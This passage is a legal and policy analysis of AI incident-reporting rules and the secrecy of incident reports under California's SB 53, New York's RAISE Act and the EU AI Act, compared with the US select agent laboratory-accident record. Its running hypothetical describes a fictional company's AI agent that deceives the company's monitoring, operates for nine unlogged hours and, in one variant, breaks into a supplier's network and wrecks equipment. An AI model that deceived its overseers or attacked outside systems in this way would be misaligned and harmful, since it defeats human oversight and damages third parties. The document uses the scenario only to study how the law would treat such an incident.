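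The list of protected recipients omits journalists and Cal OES, although Ruiz could use Cal OES's public portal and claim protection under the general law. Large developers must give monthly updates to anyone who has raised a concern through their anonymous internal channel. They must also share the disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, except any the employee has accused.

These rules give a company some reason to be candid with Cal OES. Corvane might hesitate to leave out what happened in January if someone on its safety team could tell the Attorney General about it. But the public would not see that employee's report either, because the records exemption covers it. The Attorney General's annual summary of such reports, also due from January 2027, must be anonymised and aggregated.

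### How the secrecy came about

Senator Scott Wiener's previous AI safety bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits and a means of shutting models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the group's findings on 17 June 2025. It took no position on particular legislation but proposed a "trust but verify" approach. Under this approach, as Ziosi and colleagues explain in their Carnegie study, companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check that evidence.

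Senator Scott Wiener was already carrying SB 53, and on 9 July his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that he had rebuilt it around those recommendations. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the result "light-touch" and narrower than its predecessor. At that stage the bill's threshold for a catastrophe was more than 100 deaths. The enacted version lowered it to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so not every late change weakened the bill.

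California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify any law that limits public access to official records. SB 53 meets this requirement with a one-sentence finding about public safety and incident response. The finding gives a good reason to withhold some passages from some reports, but it does not explain why a harmless report should stay secret. By contrast, the Act's opening findings call public-facing information sharing a key instrument of transparency and state that "the government and the public" need timely and accurate information.

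These findings may be reconcilable if the Legislature wanted the public to learn about developers' plans and the government to learn about their failures. The public would then rely on officials to notice when a developer's failures are inconsistent with its plans.

Supporters saw the Act as a first step. Its sponsors included the AI policy group Encode and the Secure AI Project. Ziosi and colleagues argue that its purpose is to generate evidence for later laws. Critics doubted that it would produce enough evidence. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough," and objected that the Act has no systematic way to verify compliance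 and that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

The critics have the better case on incident reports. Outsiders can compare a published safety framework with what a company does. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law in connection with its GPT-5.3 Codex model, and OpenAI denied it. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, so the public knew about the complaint but could not follow it further. Nobody outside government can check an incident report against a company's conduct in this way, and Cal OES has no inspectors to do it.

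California has since begun to add to the Act. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes new laws that set standards for third-party audits of AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it after the Hugging Face break-in. The Assembly's privacy committee scheduled a hearing for 27 October 2026 to review SB 53's results. The next day, Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that legislators had questioned AI executives and wanted broader rules.

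### New York's shorter deadline

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators would rewrite it, largely to match California's law. The rewrite became law on 27 March 2026 (LegiPlex, 2026).

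The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's four kinds of incident word for word and requires the same brief report. It differs mainly in timing and in what officials may do with the information.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
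| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has |
| Exempt from state records requests | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, employee reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries, including copies sent to other agencies |
| Sharing internal-use summaries with other government bodies | Not on the list of permitted transfers | Permitted |
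| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| First annual report | January 2027 | January 2028 |

Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only once an incident had definitely taken place. Legislators won the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief trigger in negotiation. The trigger may matter more than the deadline, because under California's wording Corvane could spend weeks deciding whether its agent's conduct amounted to a critical safety incident and argue that it had not yet "discovered" one. In New York, the 72 hours would start once Corvane knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. If Ruiz's discovery on 4 March was enough, the report would be due on 7 March. New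 York also adopted the condition that an incident demonstrate increased catastrophic risk, so Corvane could still argue that this one did not.

The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists among the law's improvements on California's that it "expands access to critical safety incident reports." That access expands only within government, where New York's office can share reports and internal-use summaries more freely, and the shared copies remain exempt from the state's public-records law. The new office will charge developers fees to cover its costs and can make rules, which could give it more expertise and flexibility than Cal OES. But the final law has no whistleblower protections, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes, so New York officials will depend more heavily on what companies choose to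 write.

Illinois has enacted a third law, SB 315, with the same definition of an incident. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three.

### Could federal law displace the state rules?

By November 2026, no federal statute had displaced the California or New York law. The Trump administration has pressed for national AI legislation to replace differing state rules, but Mission Local reported in September that the United States still had no comprehensive AI law. In November, Ziosi and colleagues were still advising California on how to carry out SB 53.

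SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If Corvane's agent had been working under a defence contract whose secrecy terms forbade disclosure, Corvane might not have to report the incident to California, even without a federal law pre-empting SB 53.

Cal OES may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that complied with it would then satisfy the state's reporting rules, even if the federal standard required no report to California. New York allows the same substitution but requires developers to send its office a copy of each incident report when they send it to federal authorities. California has no such requirement, so a designation could leave Cal OES without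 the reports it needs for its annual summary. A federal agency would hold the originals, and FOIA would govern public access to them.

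## What does the EU AI Act require and conceal?

California asks a developer for a short statement of what happened in an incident. The EU also expects the developer to explain why it happened, and the office that receives the report can demand more evidence and impose large fines. However, the EU duty begins only after serious harm, and EU law is less clear than California's about who may read the report.

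### Which companies and which harms

Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, a provider must keep track of, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A provider is a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market.

This duty applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 52, as reproduced in *CHAPTER V* by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. The category has no revenue test, so it also covers a well-funded start-up with few sales.

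The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This list is much broader than California's in one respect. If a chatbot gave a user dangerous medical advice and the user died, the provider would probably have to report it in the EU, but usually not under SB 53's narrower categories. An AI agent's $900 million attack on a bank probably falls outside SB 53 too. It would be more likely to count in the EU, although lawyers could argue about whether lost money is harm to property. The Act doesn't define how bad "serious" harm must be. Euractiv's *OpenAI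 n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a September 2026 news report, notes that the law is not entirely clear on this point.

In another respect the EU's list is narrower than California's, because it has no category for a model that deceives its developer. Corvane's agent deceived the company's monitoring but injured nobody and damaged nothing, so the incident is not serious under the EU definition.

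Article 55 applies to companies that provide models, but the definition of a "serious incident" refers to an "AI system", which is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot or an agent. If a system causes harm, the provider of the underlying model can reasonably treat that as an incident involving its model, but if a thief has copied the model's weights and not yet used them, it is hard to say which system has malfunctioned.

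It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company has not released. Article 3 excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Yet under the European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's preamble, a company should report a serious incident caused by the "development or use" of its model. A recital helps courts to interpret a law but cannot override its articles. If Corvane's agent ran on a model that Corvane already sold in Europe, the exclusion would do little to help the company. If it ran on an unreleased successor, Corvane could argue that the Act did not yet cover the model. SB 53 avoids this argument because its duties start with the training run.

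Commentators disagree about whether the EU AI Act required a report of the break-in at Hugging Face. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the break-in reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that a report was required.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to report incidents to the market surveillance authorities of the country where they occurred. The European Commission (2025) stated that its draft guidance on this requirement did not cover the reporting duty for general-purpose models.

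### Deadlines and contents under the Code of Practice

Article 55 sets no deadline in days for reports and doesn't list what they must contain. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies both. Samwald, Bengio and their colleagues are independent experts who drafted the Code's Safety and Security chapter through a process the Commission organised. Companies that sign the chapter commit to sending an initial report by a deadline that depends on the harm.

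| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, theft of model weights, or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

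The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Suspecting a causal link "with reasonable likelihood" is enough. This trigger is closer to New York's than to California's. The Code allows later reports in exceptional circumstances but does not define them.

Three of the four deadlines match those for high-risk systems in Article 73. The drafters added the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, which may help explain why it fits the Act poorly. A breach is not among the harms listed in Article 3, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. A company whose weights were stolen could therefore argue that it owed no report until the theft led to one of those harms. The better reading of the Code is that the drafters wanted thefts reported at once, since they named them, but the Code cannot expand a legal duty, so the company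 would still have an argument.

To see how the stages work, suppose Corvane's agent ran on a model that the company sells in Europe, and used part of its nine unlogged hours to break into a parts supplier's network. There it wrecked control equipment worth several million euros. Dana Ruiz discovers this on the evening of 4 March. Corvane must send the initial report by 9 March, because the deadline for a cyberattack is shorter than the one for damage to property. The report must give, to the best of Corvane's knowledge:

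1. when the incident began and ended
2. the harm, and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to it, directly or indirectly
4. the model involved
5. what material shows the model's involvement
6. what Corvane has done or intends to do
7. what, if anything, Corvane recommends that the authorities do

If the incident is still unresolved, an intermediate report is due at least every four weeks, so Corvane would have to send one by 6 April. This report updates the earlier information and adds whatever the company has learned since. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, so if Corvane resolved the incident on 30 April, it would have until 29 June.

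The final report must also include a root cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs and other factors behind those outputs, and any failure of the company's safeguards. It must cover patterns that the company noticed while monitoring the model and can reasonably connect to the incident, including data on near misses.

These requirements make it much harder for Corvane to leave out what happened in January, which it could do in California. A root cause analysis that omitted a known weakness in the safeguards would be plainly incomplete. Corvane's lawyers might still start the initial report's chain of events on 4 March and hope that nobody asked about the weeks before.

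The Code tries to limit that option by requiring companies to document relevant information before an incident. Samwald and colleagues explain that the evidence is often scattered and a company may have lost or overwritten it before it learns of a serious incident. Signatories must keep their documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. A note from January about the logging settings should therefore exist, and the AI Office could request it. Signatories must also look for incidents in police reports, the press, social media and research papers. They must tell users and other companies how to report incidents to the signatory or to the authorities.

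Even the original episode, in which the agent deceived Corvane and harmed nobody, could reach the AI Office by a different route. Signatories give the office a Model Report, which explains why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must update it when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation, and the Code lists near misses as an example. The company must give the office the updated report within five business days of approving it. Like SB 53's summaries of internal use, this route depends on the company's judgement of what the episode means, but the report comes with a detailed account of the model and its safeguards.

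On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for serious-incident reports, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* records. The form's fields follow the Code's list. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law-firm group act legal, notes that the form has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The omission is minor, but officials who receive several versions of a report will need to know which is the latest.

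### Companies that did not sign

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Several of the other signatories make smaller models to which the safety chapter does not apply. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the reporting commitment. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

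A company that stays outside the Code still has to report serious incidents. Article 55 requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. It has no fixed deadline but must report "without undue delay". It might persuade the Commission that three weeks was reasonable for a complicated attack, though officials would probably compare its conduct with the Code's five days. Signing the Code commits a company to exact promises but gives it some certainty about what officials will accept.

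Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. Under the Code, smaller companies may be exempt from some reporting commitments.

### Fines, inspections and the 2026 amendment

The reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that requests for information, access to models and recalls would begin on 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, so an incident involving one of these older models may not have to be reported yet, even though many people still use it.

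The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million. A company would therefore have far more to lose by hiding a failure from the EU than from California, if it thought officials might find out.

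The AI Office is also better placed to find out because the Commission, unlike Cal OES, can demand documents and test a model itself. The Act also lets it fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. Corvane might risk a vague initial report, but it would be reckless to repeat that account after officials had asked in writing when it first knew about the logging settings. The Commission has begun to use these powers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it was still assessing both companies' answers in early December.

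These powers make the lack of use protection more important. Samwald and colleagues included a recital in which signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The law firms at act legal compare this to EU data protection law, under which a company that reports a data breach does not automatically face sanctions, but they add that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice. The recital means only that the act of reporting does not prove wrongdoing. It does not stop the Commission from opening an investigation because of Corvane's sentence about January, or the damaged supplier from relying on the same facts in a claim for compensation.

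The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, the law firm Cooley reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the regulation postpones the obligations for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 and expands the AI Office's enforcement role. The amended Article 3 still defines a serious incident by reference to an AI system and still excludes models used for research before release. Legislators missed an early chance to settle both doubts about what a model provider must report, although they could hardly have drawn on the break-ins that became public that month.

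### What the AI Office must keep to itself

Article 55 sends any information that the Commission obtains under it to the Act's general confidentiality rule, "including trade secrets". That rule is the EU AI Act's *Article 78*. It requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, so as to protect certain interests in particular:

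- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets
- the effective application of the Act, including inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

Article 78 protects certain interests, whereas the select agent statute names a type of document and forbids its release. A page of Corvane's report might involve several of those interests or none. The date of the attack is not a trade secret, but the method the agent used to get through the supplier's defences could help criminals until the supplier repairs those defences.

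The European Commission's *Recital 167* justifies this secrecy as a way to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation of competent authorities on Union and national level". A French regulator, for instance, will share more with Brussels if it trusts Brussels not to publish the material. The recital does not make the usual argument that secrecy encourages companies to be candid. Congress and California's Legislature did not justify their secrecy rules that way either.

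Article 78 allows warnings to the public and exchanges of information between authorities. If Corvane's agent had used a flaw that other companies shared, the Commission could alert them without publishing the report. The Commission can also pass confidential information to regulators outside the EU, but only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. California has no equivalent safeguard when Cal OES sends a report to a federal agency.

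The Article requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it, so a report could disappear from the public files before anyone asks for it. This rule could matter more to historians than to journalists. Corvane must keep its own records for five years, but outsiders cannot use the access regulation to demand them from a private company.

The Commission is more open about whether a report exists than about what it contains. A spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on one security incident. The public can learn from such answers whether a company has reported an incident, which may be as useful as a redacted copy of the report.

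Outsiders can expect little beyond such answers. Neither Article 55 nor the Code requires the AI Office to publish the number of incidents, so the EU has no counterpart to California's annual report. Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The duty to publish does not cover their incident reports.

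### Could a journalist obtain Corvane's report?

Suppose a journalist hears about the wrecked equipment and asks the Commission for everything that Corvane sent. Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law, covers the request. Article 78 does not obviously exempt the reports, because it requires officials to respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes the access regulation. The Commission would normally ask Corvane for its views, and Corvane would object.

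The Commission would probably cite Corvane's commercial interests or its own investigation, but an overriding public interest can outweigh either. The public security exception is absolute, but it would apply to the passages on how the agent broke in and perhaps little else.

Under the ordinary procedure, officials would read the report, withhold the passages that would cause harm and release the rest. The journalist might receive the dates, the type of damage and Corvane's description of its repairs. Sometimes, however, the EU courts let an institution rely on a general presumption of confidentiality. According to the law firm Jacobacci's summary of one such case, the institution can then refuse a request based on the document's category, without examining each document or releasing a redacted version. The requester can still try to show that the presumption does not fit the document or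 that an overriding public interest favours release, but both are difficult for a journalist who has never seen the report.

The answer therefore depends on whether incident reports form such a category. The leading ruling on documents that a company must submit to an EU regulator is *PTC Therapeutics v EMA*, which the Court of Justice decided on 22 January 2020. PTC had sent the European Medicines Agency (EMA) a clinical study report to get a medicine authorised. When a third party asked to see it, the agency blacked out some passages and decided to release the rest. PTC sued to stop the release, and other companies sued over toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine. According to the Brussels law firm Van Bael & Bellis, the companies argued that a presumption of confidentiality should cover the whole of each report.

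The Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union before it rules, had argued for a general presumption of confidentiality, according to the law firm Plesner (2020). The Court disagreed, saying in its press release that the agency "was not obliged to apply such a presumption". According to a summary by CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, a company that objects must instead explain the nature, purpose and scope of the data whose release would undermine its commercial interests.

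If the same standard applied to Corvane, a general complaint about embarrassment would fail. Corvane would have to point to particular passages, perhaps the ones describing how its monitoring software works, and explain how a competitor could use them. The fact that it knew about the flaw in January would be hard to defend as a commercial secret, however much disclosing that fact might hurt the company's reputation.

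Yet the ruling would help the journalist less than it seems to, because in PTC's case the agency wanted to release the report and the company wanted to stop it. The Court held that the agency did not have to presume confidentiality, which leaves open whether an institution that prefers secrecy may presume it. The Commission could therefore rely on the judgment with some confidence to publish Corvane's report, but a journalist could not do the same to challenge the Commission's refusal.

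Incident reports also differ from medicines data in ways that favour secrecy. The agency was releasing material from an application to sell a medicine. Corvane's report may be the first document in an investigation that could end in a fine, and the Court has tended to protect investigation files. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), it allowed the Commission to presume that opening a cartel file would harm the companies' commercial interests and the investigation. It did so partly because EU competition law has its own strict rules on who may see and use the file. The Commission could argue that Articles 55 and 78 do the same for AI. The journalist could reply that Article 78 is a general duty to protect certain interests, with no detailed rules on access to a file. Nobody has tested either argument in court.

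The case law gives limited guidance. *We Can Only Presume* (2021), a scholarly note on the PTC judgment, describes the relationship between commercial interests and general presumptions as "shrouded in mist". *Third-party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency*, by the think tank cep, is more critical of the result. It says that the Court set a high bar for refusing access, and that the Court acknowledged the risk that others would misuse the data but did not act on it. With AI incidents, that risk includes readers repeating the attack as well as competitors copying the product.

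The journalist's best chance probably comes after the Commission has closed its investigation and the supplier has repaired its network. By then, the investigation exception and the security argument would both be much weaker. Under the access regulation, an exception lasts only as long as the document's content justifies it, normally for no more than 30 years, whereas neither SB 53 nor the select agent statute sets any time limit. An overriding public interest would also be easier to show if the journalist could name a specific danger, such as other factories using the same model with the same weakness, because a general appeal to openness is rarely enough.

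Even a decision to disclose might come too late for the information to be newsworthy. The medicines agency decided to release PTC's report on 25 November 2015, and the Court of Justice rejected the company's objections more than four years later.

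## What did secrecy do to the record of laboratory accidents?

The AI reporting laws are too new to show how secrecy affects a record of failures, but the select agent programme has collected reports for more than twenty years. Auditors and journalists have uncovered enough about what happened in the laboratories to check the official account against it.

### What the programme counted

The first full accounting appeared in 2012, ten years after Congress created the duty to report. In *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss and Release Reports in the United States*, CDC officials Henkel, Miller and Weyant examined the reports that laboratories filed from 2004 to 2010. According to *Pathogen Security*, a review of the select agent rules, they counted 639 reports of releases, 88 of losses and none of theft. Investigators confirmed only one of the losses, a fungus sample that disappeared in transit.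 The FBI concluded that a commercial shipping facility had destroyed it.

The releases led to 11 infections: six with *Brucella*, four with the bacterium that causes tularemia and one with a soil fungus. Nobody died, and none of the infected workers passed the disease on. CIDRAP News' *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013) reports that researchers calculated a rate of 1.6 infections per 10,000 authorised workers. They called this low compared with 15.9 to 22.3 illnesses per 10,000 workers in scientific research and development generally. The comparison favours the laboratories because their rate covers only infections from one class of pathogens, while the general rate covers every kind of work-related illness, including skin conditions.

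Weyant headed the CDC division that regulated these laboratories, so the regulator was in effect publishing the evidence on its own performance. The totals may well be right, but the disclosure bar kept the notices from outside researchers, and nobody independent could check the count or use the notices to study other questions.

The Federal Select Agent Program did not publish regular figures until June 2016, when it released its first public annual report, with data for 2015. Before that, the yearly counts went to Congress. Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, used FOIA to obtain some of the later documents prepared for Congress, including USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress on the Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases* (2022). That report lists eight losses, 193 releases and no thefts for 2018.

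For 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program counted nine losses, 273 releases and no thefts. One laboratory recovered its missing agent, and the programme attributed the other eight losses to record-keeping. None of the releases made anyone ill. Laboratories offered medical checks or treatment to 945 people. Of these, 876 worked at places not registered with the programme, typically clinical or diagnostic laboratories that handled a patient's sample before they knew what it contained. The other 69 worked at registered laboratories, which include the research institutions that worry the public most.

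If the fictional university had dropped its flask of tularemia bacteria in 2024, the accident would be one of those 273 releases. The annual report lists typical causes, such as spills, animal bites and needlestick injuries, but not how many releases each one caused. It also doesn't link releases to pathogens or show whether one laboratory filed a dozen reports. A biosafety officer elsewhere could not learn from it that carrying open cultures across a room was a common cause of spills.

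Two accounts of what appears to be the same shipment show how much detail a summary can remove. In a report to Congress, later obtained through FOIA, CDC described select agents that went missing on their way into the United States. The FBI traced them to Belgium, where they had been incinerated. The entry does not name the agent or the intended recipient. Claims Journal's *Report Finds Accidents at Nation’s High-Risk Biolabs Increasing* (2007), which drew on the laboratories' own reports, identifies the shipment as plague bacteria for the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology.

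Even the full notices left out information. One reported a worker's exposure to a virus that laboratories are supposed to handle in pressure suits, but not whether the worker became ill.

The count omits some harm. The programme states that no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory since 2003. In September 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died of plague after working with a weakened strain of the bacterium. His death does not contradict the programme's statement, because the government had considered that strain safe and excluded it from the select agent rules. Other infections go unnoticed. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, a catalogue of accidents, describes cases in which routine blood tests revealed past infections that nobody could trace to a particular accident.

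### Who knew what at Texas A&M

On 9 February 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University helped with an experiment that turned *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a prolonged fever, into a fine spray. She was an experienced scientist, but she usually worked with tuberculosis and wore the protective glasses suited to that work, which did not fit tightly. Investigators later concluded that the bacteria had entered through her eyes while she was cleaning the spray chamber. The university did not have CDC's permission to spray *Brucella*, and she did not have permission to work with it.

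Most of the dates below come from October 2007 testimony by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group in Austin, Texas, learned of the hospital's phone call from university records and described it in *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again (Q Fever Cluster)*.

| Date | Event | Who knew of an infection or exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February 2006 | The worker catches *Brucella* | Nobody |
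| 22 February 2006 | CDC inspectors make a routine visit and note 47 departures from the rules | Nobody |
| 3 April 2006 | A hospital reports that three other workers have tested positive for Q fever, caused by another select agent | A professor and the university's biosafety officer |
| 16 April 2006 | A state laboratory confirms the *Brucella* infection | The worker, who tells the university |
| November 2006 | GAO staff ask whether any worker has been exposed to a select agent, and officials mention none | The officials in the meeting |
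| 10 April 2007 | The university releases e-mails about the *Brucella* case | The Sunshine Project |
| April 2007 | The university reports the *Brucella* case, and on 20 April CDC halts work with the bacterium in that laboratory | CDC |
| 24 April 2007 | The university reports the possible Q fever exposures | CDC |
| 30 June 2007 | CDC suspends all the university's select agent work | The public |

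GAO's testimony dates the routine inspection to April 2006 at one point, but its detailed chronology gives 22 February. The inspectors could not have learned of the infection on that date because the worker had no symptoms yet. They had a chance to notice the unauthorised experiments but missed them.

The Sunshine Project was reviewing laboratories that wanted to host a planned federal biodefence centre. GAO credited the discovery to FOIA, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* attributes it to a request under Texas's public-records law. The second account makes more sense, because a FOIA request to CDC would have produced nothing about an infection that the university had not reported, even if Congress had never passed the disclosure bar.

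Scoop, a New Zealand news site, reported that the university released the decisive e-mails late at night. When a reporter asked Thomas Ficht, a *Brucella* researcher there, whether the university had delayed its report, he said he was "not supposed to talk to anybody about that".

Texas A&M said in its defence that it thought it had to report only confirmed illnesses. Its interim president, Eddie Davis, said none of the workers exposed to Q fever had become sick, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007). The university also told GAO that one of those workers might have been exposed to the bacterium in a previous job in China, and that another said the exposure had happened years earlier. CDC disagreed and attributed the test results to exposures at Texas A&M. GAO found confusion over what counts as an exposure, and CDC agreed to write clearer guidance.

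That defence does not apply to the *Brucella* infection, which was a confirmed illness by 16 April 2006. Davis conceded that the university should have reported it sooner. Incompetence may explain part of the delay, since the biosafety officer told GAO that he had trained as an industrial hygienist and had no training in biosafety. But incompetence does not easily explain what happened at the November meeting, when GAO asked a direct question of a group that included all the key officials who knew. In August 2007 the officer gave GAO his written account of the infection. It was dated 17 June 2006 but discussed incidents from 2007, and the university never explained the discrepancy.

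CDC found much more once it knew where to look and sent 18 investigators in July 2007. Their 21-page report, described in CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007), listed three missing vials of a select agent and at least seven instances in which unapproved people had access to such agents. At a congressional hearing that October, a GAO official said ordinary inspections had missed so much because inspectors depend on documents and on people reporting honestly. GAO also testified that, according to experts, nobody knew whether the Texas A&M case was a small part of a larger problem or the whole of it.

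In February 2008 Texas A&M agreed to pay $1 million, then the largest fine for select agent violations. A spokesman for the health department's inspector general said there had been more than a dozen violations, so at the maximum rate the total could have passed $6 million. Edward Hammond, who had run the Sunshine Project, doubted that the fine would deter others and thought the publicity had been the greater punishment (CIDRAP News, *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses*, 2008).

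Texas A&M had filed no notice of this infection for the disclosure bar to cover, but the bar made the omission harder to detect. If CDC had published even a list of dates and institutions, the sick worker, her doctors or a colleague could have seen that the university's entry was missing. Because every notice was secret, an unreported infection looked the same as a properly reported one to anyone outside the government.

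The case may also have changed what other laboratories reported. According to Henkel and colleagues, annual reports to CDC rose from 16 in 2004 to 269 in 2010, probably because of better outreach and guidance. Hammond told Congress that his group's revelations had prompted a spike in reports (CIDRAP News, *House committee airs safety concerns about biodefense labs*, 2007). Both explanations could be true, since CDC issued new guidance in early 2008, within a year of the scandal. The rise alone cannot show whether laboratories had more accidents or reported a larger share of them.

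### What journalists and auditors found later

Eight years after the Texas A&M case, USA TODAY investigated how common such failures were. *Inside America's Secretive Biolabs* (Young and Penzenstadler, 2015) drew on incident reports, safety committee minutes and other records from laboratories across the country. It described hundreds of accidents, safety violations and near misses, including escaped laboratory mice and failed protective suits. It also reported that federal regulators had taken action over serious safety or security failures at more than 100 laboratories since 2003, but would not name the laboratories.

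The secrecy extended beyond accident notices to penalties. The public could learn that the government had punished a laboratory, but not which one. Regulators cited the 2002 Act, which allows inspection reports to be withheld if releasing them would be dangerous. That danger is easier to show when a laboratory still has a broken lock than when it was fined years ago for poor training.

USA TODAY kept pressing for the names under FOIA, and in May 2016 CDC disclosed that its own laboratories were among the offenders and had been referred six times for possible enforcement action. CDC therefore had an institutional interest in keeping the names secret. It might have withheld them anyway, but a regulator that also runs laboratories is poorly placed to decide whether publishing their violations would endanger the public. Denigan-Macauley (2017), in *High-Containment Laboratories*, told Congress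 on GAO's behalf that the programme was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw. CDC and the agriculture department both ran laboratories that held select agents.

GAO had found a different gap in 2016, when it examined failures to kill pathogens before sending them to laboratories not equipped to handle live ones. The best-known failure was at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that had shipped live anthrax to other laboratories for about a decade. The select agent programme counted ten such failures from 2003 to 2015, and GAO found 11 more. The programme's reporting form had no way to identify this kind of accident, so officials could not reliably find the cases in their own files.

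Keeping the notices from the public probably contributed little to that undercount, since auditors with access to the files found what the programme had missed. But if the notices had been published, even with the names removed, outside researchers could have searched them for the same pattern years earlier.

In 2014, CDC's senior leaders learned of an accident at their own agency more than a month after its influenza team did. A CDC influenza laboratory had contaminated samples of a mild bird flu with the much deadlier H5N1 strain and sent some of them to an agriculture department laboratory in Georgia, where chickens died. That laboratory told the CDC influenza team about the H5N1 on 23 May. The senior leaders heard about it only in early July, and CDC's director, Tom Frieden, announced it on 11 July. The virus had stayed inside high-containment laboratories, which may be why the staff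 did not treat the discovery as urgent.

A public-records rule could not have produced a report that the influenza team had not yet given its superiors. The case for publicity here is indirect. After CDC disclosed in June that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax, the attention gave its leaders a strong reason to look for other accidents and announce what they found.

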